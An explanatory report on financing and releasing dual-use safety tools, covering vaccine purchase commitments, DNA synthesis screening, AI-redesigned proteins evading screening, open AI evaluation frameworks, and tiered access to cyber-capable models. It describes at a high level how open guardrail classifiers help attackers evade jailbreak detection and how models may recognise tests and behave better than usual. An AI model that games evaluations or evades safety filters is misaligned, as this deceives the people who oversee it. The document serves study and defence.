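A development grant pays a team's costs before anyone knows whether the tool will succeed. It suits best-shot problems and teams without capital. It also gives the funder influence early, when the developer needs money most. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, uses this influence to set conditions on who will get the product. Grants fail when the funder backs the wrong team. Researchers know more than the funder about their chances of success, and they receive the money whether or not the tool works. A grant may also produce a working prototype without funding to manufacture the product.

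Under an advance purchase commitment, a funder promises to buy a tool at a set price if it meets a specification. The funder pays only on delivery, so it doesn't have to choose among teams. Setting the price in advance also solves what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a vaccine factory costs $100 million to build and each dose then costs $1 to make. Selling 50 million doses at $4 would cover both costs and leave $50 million. But once the factory exists, its owner would rather sell at $1.50 than leave it idle, and governments can use this to bargain for a lower price. A company that expects this to happen builds a small factory or none.

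Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, analysed this bargaining formally and found that the best design depends on how close the product is to market. A commitment for a distant product has to reward research, while one for a product in late trials mainly has to reward building enough capacity. Even a well-funded commitment can fail if it is badly designed. If it only adds a subsidy to each dose, a sole supplier can build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, but more slowly. Companies may also lobby for a specification that fits their own product and excludes their rivals'.

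A commitment that pays for each dose used also works poorly for the rarest threats, because it pays nothing if the event never comes. For these threats, the funder has to pay for readiness, for example through a yearly fee to keep a production line on standby.

Subsidies for use cover part of the price each time somebody buys or runs an existing tool, as with OpenAI's subsidised access for essential services. They can raise coverage quickly, and the funder can target the weakest members of a network. But some of the money goes to users who would have paid anyway, and the benefit may stop when the funding ends. Subsidies also achieve little where price is not the obstacle, such as at a utility with nobody to install a scanner.

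A legal mandate makes the owners of the risk pay for protection, while the government pays for inspection. In the two-firm example, a law requiring protection at a cost of 19 makes both firms better off without any subsidy. A fine also costs the government less than a subsidy, because a fine large enough to work rarely has to be collected. Mandates fail when nobody enforces them, or when owners comply only on paper, as officers may have done with the coded locks on nuclear weapons. They also fail when owners can't afford to comply, and the government may then need to add a subsidy.

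### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-documented advance purchase commitment is the one for pneumococcal vaccine, which *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reviewed after its first decade. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Vaccines for the strains found in developing countries were already in late-stage trials, so the main task was to get companies to build enough capacity and sell at a low price.

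Gavi, an international alliance that helps low-income countries buy vaccines, launched the scheme in 2009 for 73 countries. Companies competed for ten-year contracts with the price capped at $3.50 a dose. The designers expected a need for 200 million doses a year, and each company's share of the fund matched the share of those doses it promised to supply. This prevented a small factory from slowly collecting the whole fund. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, which secured each company 15% of the fund, or $225 million, as an extra payment on its first sales. Both raised their commitments as Gavi asked for more.

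By 2016, 60 of the 73 countries were using the vaccine, and companies were supplying more than 160 million doses a year, enough for over 50 million children. By 2018, nearly half of the target children in the 73 countries had received the full course, a higher share than worldwide. Kremer and colleagues report that more than 150 million children were immunised, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. At the initial prices, the vaccine cost only $83 for each year of healthy life it saved.

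These figures measure the vaccine's value, but not how much of it the commitment caused, since the companies might have supplied poor countries anyway. As a partial check, Kremer and colleagues compared the scheme with Gavi's purchases of rotavirus vaccine, which prevents a diarrhoeal disease, over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in the 73 countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. One comparison between two vaccines can't separate the commitment's effect from those of other differences, such as the manufacturers' problems with each product. All three economists also helped to design the scheme, and the summary of outside reviews in *Unjournal Evals* lists robustness checks on their estimates as an obvious next step. It is easier to accept their more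 modest claim that, because the vaccine is so valuable, the commitment was worthwhile if there was even a small chance that it sped up adoption.

Campaigners objected that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. The economists replied that wasting some money by overpaying is better than risking that children go without a vaccine. They calculated that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 even if there was only a 4% risk that the companies would refuse $2, though this depends on what else the savings could have bought. They concede that both companies stayed when the price fell to $2.90, so at least one would probably have accepted less from the start. Poorer countries in the Americas that buy outside the scheme pay $12 or more.

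The commitment did less to raise coverage in the places hardest to reach. Countries could join only if 70% of their children already received the basic vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which excluded those with the weakest health services. Countries that joined also had to pay part of the price. India, by far the largest of the 73 countries, didn't start until 2017, and by 2020 it had only a limited programme in five states. The contract solved the supply problem, but a government that was slow to adopt the vaccine could still leave most of its children unprotected.

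### COVAX

COVAX tried something similar in an emergency, when every country wanted the same vaccine at once. CEPI, Gavi, WHO and UNICEF set it up in April 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines for rich and poor countries together. Wealthier participants would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer ones. The target was 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, including 950 million for the poorer group.

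*COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), an independent evaluation commissioned by Gavi's board, reports that COVAX started fast by historical standards. Rich countries began vaccinating in December 2020, and COVAX delivered its first doses to India in January 2021 and to other poorer countries in February, whereas low-income countries had typically waited years for new vaccines. But deliveries stayed small and irregular until the middle of the year, rose slowly in the third quarter and picked up sharply only in the fourth. By the end of December COVAX had shipped 957 million doses, less than half its target. The poorer countries received 833 million of these, close to the 950 million meant for them, but most arrived late in the year.

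Rich countries had bought vaccines first. By August 2020, the United States had agreements with at least six developers entitling it to 800 million doses, while COVAX had signed only with the Serum Institute of India. The United Kingdom ordered more than five doses per person. By the end of that year, COVAX had only two binding contracts, for 200 million doses from the Serum Institute and 170 million from AstraZeneca. COVAX's planners had expected rich countries to buy for themselves, but Cooper and colleagues found that the planners underestimated how much those countries would buy and how quickly.

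COVAX also depended heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which it expected to supply 64% of its doses for the first five months of 2021. In April, during a deadly second wave, India halted vaccine exports. Cooper and colleagues still consider the choice of supplier reasonable, because it isn't clear that anyone else could have offered similar volumes at the time. Gavi had paid the company $300 million in advance to expand its factories, and the expansion increased the world's supply, though most of the added doses went to people in India.

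Most contracts had no enforceable delivery dates, so COVAX could do little when shipments were late. Some people the evaluators interviewed believed that manufacturers served richer customers first. For Pfizer's vaccine, COVAX paid an estimated $6.75 a dose for the poorer countries, while high-income countries paid $20.85 on average. The evidence is not decisive, since production problems and missing legal agreements also caused delays. If manufacturers did favour richer customers, COVAX's low prices may have delayed its deliveries.

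Fundraising for the poorer countries began only in July 2020, and Gavi's rules didn't allow it to sign binding contracts without funds to back them. Some insiders blamed this for COVAX's slow start, while others said that no finished deal ever waited for cash. Gavi signed several large contracts months after substantial money was available, which supports the second account. COVAX borrowed the name "Advance Market Commitment" from the earlier scheme for pneumococcal vaccines, but it never offered a guarantee to the market as a whole. The earlier guarantee had rested on a dedicated fund and legal arrangements that took years to put in place.

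COVAX's original design made no provision for donated doses, but they eventually filled much of the gap. They made up about half of its deliveries in 2021. The most important source was an American agreement with Pfizer, which began in June at 500 million doses and grew to a billion in September. Recipients refused some of rich countries' surplus doses because they were too close to expiry.

By the end of 2021, COVAX had supplied low-income countries with enough COVID-19 vaccine to give 22% of their people a first dose, but only 9% had received one from any source. Late deliveries explain part of the gap. Countries also lacked refrigeration, syringes and staff, and in some places too few people still wanted the vaccine. In June 2021 Gavi approved $775 million to help countries deliver vaccines, but little of it had reached them by December.

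The shortage then turned into a surplus. At the start of 2022 COVAX had access to up to 4 billion doses while demand was falling, which left it with commitments that could cost several billion dollars. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) covers the following two years, when COVAX renegotiated contracts and put more effort into getting people vaccinated. Between January and November 2022, the share of people who had completed a first course rose from 28% to 52% in the 92 countries. When COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses, about the number it had promised by the end of 2021.

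More money alone would probably not have met the original date. Cooper and colleagues doubt that COVAX could have outbid rich countries even with more money from the start, and a bidding war would have raised prices without quickly adding doses. Paying for factories in several countries before the pandemic would have addressed the shortage more directly, since one government's export ban would then have stopped only part of the supply. Poorer countries have also asked for a share of vaccines in return for the pathogen samples they provide, which would give them a claim that doesn't depend on outbidding anyone.

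## Publishing detection and safety tools openly

COVAX ran short of vaccines because factories could make only so many doses. Software has no such limit, since each extra copy costs almost nothing. Developers can put a threat-detection program online for everyone to download, but that includes the people it is meant to catch.

### What open release gives to each side

Anyone can use openly released software without paying for it or asking permission. A laboratory in a country where the developer has no office can start using the program the same day. Users can adapt it, for example by adding their own country's list of regulated pathogens. Outsiders can also read the code and test it. Such checks matter for tools against rare attacks, because flaws in these tools may otherwise stay hidden for years.

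Publishing a detector openly is risky because attackers can test against it repeatedly. Suppose a detector catches 97% of harmful items. An attacker trying to get past a live service will probably fail the first time, and each failure may bring an investigation, but an attacker with his own copy can test as many variants as he likes in private. If each variant has an independent 3% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of n variants passes is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is about 50% for 23 variants and 95% for 100. In practice the chances aren't independent, and a variant that passes may no longer do what the attacker wanted.

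Criminals have paid for this kind of testing. From 2009 to 2016, a service called Scan4You let malware writers check their files against dozens of antivirus products without the antivirus companies finding out. According to the US Department of Justice, one customer tested a program that went on to steal about 40 million payment card numbers. A US court sentenced one of the service's operators to 14 years in prison in 2018. Most of the products were commercial and had secret code, but attackers only needed a working copy.

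Some detectors face no such opponent. A natural virus doesn't study the software at a sequencing station, so publishing that software costs little.

### How companies check a DNA order

DNA synthesis companies face an opponent who might study their software. A customer sends a sequence as text, and the company makes the DNA and ships it, usually within days. Before the DNA ships, screening software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software checks both the DNA and the protein it encodes, since proteins may be similar even when the DNA differs.

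*Beyond sequence similarity* describes the usual rule, under which the software flags an order if its closest match in a comprehensive database is a known sequence of concern, and otherwise clears it. A flag normally starts a review, because a university virologist may have good reason to order part of a regulated virus. The company also verifies the customer's identity and checks whether the institution is legitimate and the stated research makes sense.

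False alarms account for much of the cost of screening. If a company receives 10,000 harmless sequences a month and the software wrongly flags 2%, staff have to review 200 sequences, which takes 100 hours at half an hour each. Shorter sequences are harder to judge because they are less likely to be unique to a dangerous organism. A 2024 US framework for suppliers of federally funded researchers asked companies to screen stretches of 200 nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) gives 13 October 2026 as the date when this length was to fall to 50. But in May 2025, a presidential order called for a revised framework. It was still pending in March 2026, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026).

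Available tools perform well on ordinary cases. The US standards agency NIST sent the developers of several tools a set of sequences without saying which were dangerous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly. When the tools disagreed about a sequence, usually only one differed from the rest, because its developers defined a sequence of concern differently or used another method. The test covered baseline sequences, so it provides little evidence of how well the tools would catch an order that an opponent had disguised.

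### Two free tools that keep different things secret

The Common Mechanism is a free screening program from IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Swiss nonprofit. *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Wheeler et al., 2024) presented it as a way to help more countries adopt screening. Its code and databases are public. A company can run it offline on its own computers, so customers' orders stay in-house. IBBIS reports that researchers who test screening for weaknesses, including teams inside AI companies, often choose it first because they can inspect all of it.

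This openness limits what the list can contain. If it included a hazard that few people know about, every reader would learn that the sequence is dangerous. IBBIS has therefore been reluctant to screen for "non-obvious" sequences.

SecureDNA, another free tool, publishes its method but keeps its list of fragments secret. Cryptographers have long followed a similar rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In SecureDNA, the list acts as the key. According to SecureDNA, its operators choose random fragments from the critical regions of a hazardous sequence, then add a random selection of altered versions that they predict would still work. An attacker who knows the method still doesn't know which fragments are on the list, so he would have to change the whole sequence, and every change risks spoiling its function.

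A secret list of hazards can't be stored on every customer's computer, so the check has to run on a server. But DNA companies don't want to send their customers' confidential designs to outsiders. SecureDNA addresses both problems by turning each fragment of an order into a code, called a hash, and looking it up in a database of hashed hazards. Several separate machines compute the hash together. According to *Safeguarding DNA Synthesis*, someone who broke into some of them could not read the order, and SecureDNA itself never receives the sequence.

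Running the check on a server also means that a new entry protects every connected company at once. The operator can limit how many checks each account makes, which hinders repeated testing. But companies then depend on a connection and on one operator. The lookup requires an exact match, so it can only find fragments and variants that the operator listed in advance.

| | Common Mechanism | SecureDNA |
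|---|---|---|
| List of hazards | Public | Secret |
| Where the check runs | On the company's own computers | On servers, using hashed fragments |
| Shortest sequence it checks | 50 base pairs | 30 base pairs |
| How updates arrive | Each user installs them | The operators update the server |

The shortest lengths come from a list of tools by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Publishing the method has also let outsiders examine SecureDNA. In February 2026 Sherman presented a security analysis and reported weaknesses in the protocol SecureDNA's computers use to prove their identity to each other. SecureDNA adopted the recommended fix, though Sherman warned that other attacks might be possible.

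A company can also use both tools. If each misses 5% of dangerous orders and their misses are unrelated, only 0.25% get past both, but if they rely on the same database and miss the same orders, 5% still get through. Layers of screening therefore work best when they differ. An attacker who practises against a copy of the Common Mechanism learns nothing about SecureDNA's list, and passing both tools doesn't help him pass an identity check. Using two tools also produces more false alarms, about 4% if each wrongly flags a different 2% of orders.

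### AI-designed proteins and the 2025 patch

In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann at Microsoft began testing whether AI protein design tools could defeat biosecurity screening. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reported that screening tools could not reliably detect AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins.

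According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the researchers handled the finding like a software flaw. They first told leaders of two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. They then brought in developers of screening software and consulted Microsoft's security staff about how to handle an unknown vulnerability. They decided they could tell anyone who was already close enough to repeat the experiment within hours. The developers wrote patches, which companies received before the paper came out in October 2025, about two years after the work began.

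After the patches, the tools caught on average about 97% of the redesigned proteins that software rated most likely to work. The team did not make the dangerous proteins to check those ratings. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the AI tools it tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and evade the patched software. The remaining 3% is therefore a poor estimate of how many dangerous proteins an attacker could obtain.

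The paper left out the most sensitive data and methods. IBBIS holds them and reviews requests to use them, with different levels of access for different material. Microsoft pays for this arrangement. Other scientists can still check the work, but they have to show who they are and why they need the withheld material.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, then tested whether four tools could detect orders containing only short pieces of redesigned proteins. They gave the tools about 700,000 fragments from 5,505 proteins of concern and about 170,000 from harmless ones. Two unmodified tools reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides. Another missed too many, and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but upgraded versions of both did better. The test used only proteins that at least three of the four tools had detected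 at full length, so it measured the effect of cutting them up, not the tools' overall reliability. Several of the researchers work for organisations that make or use the tools.

They expect this kind of screening to become less effective as protein design improves, because it looks for sequences that resemble known dangers. Software that predicts what a sequence does would avoid this problem, but no such tool is ready for use. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre also considered such prediction a significant challenge for the future, and thought it mattered most that researchers had recognised the problem early.

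### Who uses the free screening tools

The American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) credits low-cost tools with helping screening spread among DNA companies, and lists the Common Mechanism, SecureDNA and SeqScreen Nano as free. IBBIS reports that companies in the United States, the European Union and China use the Common Mechanism, and names the large Chinese provider Dynegene, but does not say how many use it in total. Other companies build the tools into their products. Asimov's *SecureDNA Scanner*, for example, lets users of its genetic design software check a sequence before they order it.

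Figures on overall screening are also rough. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 the major providers commonly screened their orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which originally developed the Common Mechanism, estimated that about one order in five went unscreened, but that estimate is undated and probably old. The gap matters more than its size suggests, because a customer refused by one company can try another.

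IBBIS warns that a free tool doesn't always spread quickly, and it has hired someone to promote adoption. Some companies lack a suitable computer, so IBBIS has begun sending out cheap refurbished machines with the program installed. By mid-2026 it had sent one and received five more requests. Other companies have no staff who can use a command line, so it is testing a version with a graphical interface. A July 2026 release made the database download 100 times smaller. IBBIS can't make users install updates, though, and an old copy may miss threats that the latest one would catch. It has considered expiring licence keys, which would push users to update but make the program less open.

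IBBIS also had no dedicated funding for the program's next year. It was asking donors for $206,000 to keep one full-time developer and cover other costs, and warned that without the money it would reduce the project to basic maintenance in November 2026. A detector gradually stops working if nobody updates it, so someone has to pay for that work even when the tool is free.

Companies that use free screening software still have to pay reviewers. NTI points out that the fixed cost of screening becomes a heavier burden on companies as the price of DNA falls, and a company that skips screening can undercut the rest. This helps explain why many providers want a legal mandate. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, the head of one provider asks for national standards with consequences for those who ignore them. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google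 DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the Foundation for American Innovation's open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a US bill in January 2026 that would bind private companies. The European Commission proposed a mandate in December 2025, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US rules alone could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, because foreign companies would have to comply to sell to American customers. They warn that mandates could favour large companies, which can afford compliance more easily. Free tools reduce that advantage by making compliance cheaper for small companies.

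### Open tools for testing and filtering AI

Developers of AI safety tools face a similar choice about what to publish. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, released its evaluation framework Inspect in May 2024. Inspect provides the structure that most tests share, which consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for having the model attempt them, and a way to score the results. To test hacking ability, for example, it can run the model in an isolated environment with access to software tools. Researchers creating a new test only have to write the tasks and scoring rules, and others can rerun the test on other models.

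Independent evaluators have adopted Inspect. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses it to run benchmarks. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, switched to it from a framework METR had built. The switch is good evidence that Inspect is useful, since METR already had a working alternative.

Petri, which Anthropic published in October 2025, automates testing AI models for behaviour such as deception. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. One AI model, the auditor, then plays the user and simulates the tools that the model under test can use, and another model reads the conversation and scores it. Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 starting descriptions, and the UK AI Security Institute used an early version when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri runs on the institute's Inspect framework, which Anthropic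 could use without negotiating a licence.

The danger with these tools is that a developer trains a model on the published tests, deliberately or by accident, raising its scores without improving its behaviour elsewhere. A model may also recognise a familiar test and behave better than usual. Evaluators can respond as SecureDNA does, by running private tasks in a public framework. Outsiders can then check the method but must trust the evaluator about the tasks.

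Safety classifiers, the models behind request filters, are closer to DNA screening because users try to get past them. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard as an open-weight model in October 2025. It reads a written policy along with each message and reasons about whether the message breaks it, so an operator can change the rules without retraining the model, unlike with filters that learn fixed rules from examples. An operator can also keep its policy private even though the model is public. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better on complex risks, and that the model's reasoning takes time and computing power.

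Discord, a chat platform, and ROOST, a nonprofit that develops open safety tools, were among those that helped test the model before release. This is weaker evidence than METR's adoption of Inspect, because an organization can test a classifier without relying on it for live traffic.

Published classifiers can help attackers. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested six systems, including open ones from Meta and a closed one from Microsoft. Some attacks escaped detection every time. The researchers also found that studying a model they could download made attacks on closed systems more successful. Keeping a filter secret therefore gives less protection if it resembles a public one.

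### The AI Cyber Challenge

A tool that finds software flaws is more dangerous to publish than a classifier, unless it also repairs the flaws. In 2023, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build systems that find and repair flaws without human help. Seven teams competed in the final in August 2025. Their systems combined language models with older techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it fail.

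The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs and gave the systems the altered code. A system could prove it had found a flaw by submitting an input that triggered it. It earned more points for a patch that removed the flaw and left the program working, so the scoring rewarded repair, which an attacker has no use for.

According to DARPA, the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% and patched 25%. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11 of them. They searched 54 million lines of code, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

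No single system reached these totals. The organisers also chose programs that already had the test set-up needed for fuzzing, which many programs lack. The $152 is the average cost per task, whether or not the system found anything, and excludes the two years of development and the maintainers' work reviewing the patches.

Four teams published their systems as open source at the final, and the other three did so later. DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, offered another $1.4 million to teams that brought the technology into software used in critical infrastructure. Trail of Bits, which came second, published a version of its system that runs on a laptop.

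Making the systems usable by others has been harder. In 2026 the developers of OSS-CRS, a framework for running such systems, reported that all seven remained largely unusable outside their original teams, because each depended on cloud infrastructure from the competition that no longer existed. They adapted the winning system, Atlantis, to run on their framework and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects. The systems had been free to download for months, but they needed this kind of engineering before other people could use them.

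### Cobalt Strike and its copies

Cobalt Strike is an example of a tool made for defenders that reached attackers. Raphael Mudge released it in 2012 for security testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks and find weaknesses. After a tester gets into one computer, the software installs a small program called Beacon, which takes instructions from the tester's server. The tester can then collect passwords and move to other machines, as a real intruder would.

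Cobalt Strike was never published openly. Its owner, now Fortra, sells licences to customers it has checked, but criminals removed the licence controls from some copies and passed them around. The security company Proofpoint counted 161% more attacks using the software in 2020 than in 2019. Microsoft linked unlicensed copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

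In 2022 Google published 165 detection rules for older versions of the software. Google reasoned that criminals' copies were usually at least one version behind, so the rules would catch them without blocking licensed testers. In 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share security information, won a US court order that let them disrupt servers running unlicensed copies. In June 2024 an international police operation led by the UK's National Crime Agency reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and 593 were offline by the end of the week.

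Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, reported in March 2025 that the number of unlicensed copies it observed had fallen by 80% in two years. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't show that attacks fell by as much. Microsoft noted in 2022 that criminal groups were adopting Sliver, a free open-source program that does much the same job.

The legal case against the copies rested partly on copyright, since the criminals were using Fortra's software without a licence. Sliver's licence lets anyone copy it, so its developers cannot make that claim. Authorities can still prosecute people who use Sliver to break into computers, but a developer who publishes an attack tool openly gives up one way of stopping criminals from using it.

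## Giving dual-use tools only to checked users

Fortra sells Cobalt Strike only to customers it has checked, but the program runs on the customer's own computer, so a leaked copy keeps working for whoever has it. The most capable AI models stay on their developers' servers, so the developer can decide which requests to answer, keep a record of them, and close an account that turns out to belong to a criminal. Closing the account ends the criminal's access unless somebody has stolen the model itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on this control in 2026, when they offered their strongest hacking models only to approved defenders.

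### Three degrees of restriction

Such programmes put into practice differential access, which Ee and colleagues set out in *Asymmetry by Design*. They complain that developers usually restrict a capability according to how attackers could misuse it, without working out which defenders could use it safely. They describe three approaches, which get stricter as the capability gets more dangerous.

A developer promotes access when a capability adds little to what attackers can already get. It may publish the model for anyone to download, and it recruits defenders, for instance by giving early access and financial incentives to start-ups that protect power and water systems. The weakness is that nobody oversees how people use the tool.

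A developer sorts users into tiers of access. In Ee and colleagues' example, companies that make operating systems and security products get a model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and independent researchers can use a model to write a demonstration that a flaw is exploitable, but not to plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary version. Running such a scheme takes staff and technical controls, and the vetting slows down legitimate users.

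A developer denies access by default when a capability would give a small criminal group the powers of a state, or would find and exploit flaws too fast for the usual process of reporting and repairing them. Only a few defenders get access, under constant monitoring. In one version, only the operator, perhaps a government, uses the model. It runs simulated attacks on the systems of organisations that want this and tells them what it found.

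To choose among the three, a developer rates the model's hacking skills on a scale such as the UK AI Security Institute's, which runs from 0 (no skill) through 3 (a practitioner with three to ten years' experience) to 6 (a well-resourced state). The model's overall rating is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another is rated 5. The developer also has to account for abilities that others could easily add to the model. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave existing models supporting software, the models carried out multi-step attacks that they previously couldn't.

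The developer also rates defenders on how well they could use and guard the tool, and on how many other people depend on them. The maker of a phone operating system scores high on both. A small water utility matters a great deal to its town but may have weak security, so if it were given a powerful model, attackers who broke in could get the model too. Ee and colleagues would give priority to software suppliers and security contractors, whose work also protects organisations like the utility.

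The skill score is a stand-in for risk, which is much harder to estimate directly. The score leaves out what attackers could get elsewhere, a factor Shevlane and Dafoe treat as central.

Even the strictest approach gives some defenders access, because refusing everyone wouldn't keep attackers from getting similar tools. Attackers may use an open-weight model slightly behind the best ones, steal a better one or, if they work for a state, build their own. Defenders would then first encounter such a tool when it was used against them. Ee and colleagues call this gap between attackers and defenders an "offensive overhang".

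A simple calculation shows why the checks get stricter. Let p be the chance that an applicant is an attacker, H the extra harm an attacker would do with the tool, and B the harm a genuine defender would prevent with it. Admitting the applicant reduces expected harm when (1 − p)B > pH, which means

p < B / (B + H)

If the harm from giving a tool to an attacker (H) is 9 times the benefit of giving it to a defender (B), the developer can accept a 10% chance that an applicant is an attacker. If H is 999 times B, the developer has to be 99.9% sure that each applicant is a defender. The developer therefore needs better evidence about every user when a tool raises H faster than B. But H includes only the harm the tool adds, so it shrinks as attackers get similar tools elsewhere, and a check that once made sense may end up only delaying defenders.

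### What OpenAI's two tiers unlock

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for giving defenders models that refuse fewer requests. It grew out of a pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI ran alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model whose safeguards could also catch legitimate developers. OpenAI wanted very few users to need the programme, according to its *Cyber Safety*. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that by September 2026 thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak.

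Filters around a model can block an ordinary user's request, and the model itself may decline it because of its training, even with the filters off. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers on 10 August that relax these protections. Daybreak Blue removes the filters, and OpenAI recommends it for reading code for flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins and checking that patches work. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for security work and that decline fewer requests. Its members can develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and carry out penetration tests (attacks on a system with its owner's permission).

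OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test made up of requests to chain exploits, bypass a login, gain administrator rights and perform similar tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of these requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Red, completed 95.0%. The previous specialised model completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals. One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a program that gets past the Mac's password store and decrypts a browser's cookies, the small files that can keep a user logged in. Of the models OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

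The test measures how often a model complies, not how often its answer works. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* could not verify the figures independently. The figures are also a poor guide to how useful Blue is, because the test consists mostly of requests that OpenAI reserves for Red. An analyst taking apart a suspicious file may gain far more from Blue than half a percentage point, but OpenAI gave no figure for that kind of work.

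OpenAI reported mixed results for GPT-5.6-Cyber. It did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits and at finding severe new ones, but worse at searching a program for flaws and writing them up. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on a harder exploit test under the standard limit of 300 turns. So in August, Red mainly gave its members permission, along with some extra skill. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported instead that the specialised model beat OpenAI's other models at every task.

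GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, widened the gap in skill. ANI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that it scored 48.5% on the test of known flaws, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI rated its hacking ability "Critical", one class above its predecessor's, and gave it only to selected Red customers.

Blue access has meanwhile fallen behind OpenAI's model releases. In late November OpenAI listed GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna among the models that refuse less for Blue members. The list did not include Astra or the newer GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models, where Blue members get the same safeguards as the public. OpenAI says it is working on reducing Astra's refusals for Blue members. ANI reports that in one benchmark of remote attacks, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Blue access refused all of them.

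| | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| Models with fewer refusals | None | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older general models | Newer general models too, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |
| Typical work | Code review and patching | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Penetration tests, exploit development |
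| Advanced requests completed, August 2026 | 1.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 2.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 95.0% (GPT-5.6-Cyber) |

### How the checks work

Individual applicants must be adults with a paid plan. They first register at least two secure ways of signing in, one of them a physical security key, after which passwords and text-message codes no longer work for their account. They then prove their identity, and OpenAI weighs this together with the intended use, the risk, and how much the applicant could strengthen other people's security. Completing every step doesn't guarantee approval. Existing individual members had until 1 October 2026 to meet the new sign-in rules.

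The physical key matters because criminals often steal accounts by luring people to a fake login page. The key holds a secret that never leaves the device and works only on the genuine site, so a fake page collects nothing useful. The key doesn't help if the criminal already controls a computer where the owner has signed in.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer route for organisations. The organisation fills in a form, and Persona, an identity-checking company, asks it to prove that it is a real business. OpenAI then does its own checks and decides whether the organisation gets Blue, Red or both. Even after approval, every control stays off until an administrator turns it on for particular people or projects. Red members also have to use single sign-on, which puts every login under the employer's control. GPT-6 Cyber normally accepts requests from programs only if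 they come from network addresses on an approved list, so a thief who copied an access key would also need access to the organisation's network.

Members promise to use the models only on systems they own or have permission to test. They may not resell access or build it into a product for customers. Members can still lie, but the promise gives OpenAI grounds to act against those who break it, and the identity check lets OpenAI know who they are. OpenAI also monitors use and keeps some refusals in place even for Red. Monitoring is a drawback for defenders, because their requests may describe unrepaired flaws in their own systems. Daybreak does not include OpenAI's option to retain no customer data, which organisations have to request separately.

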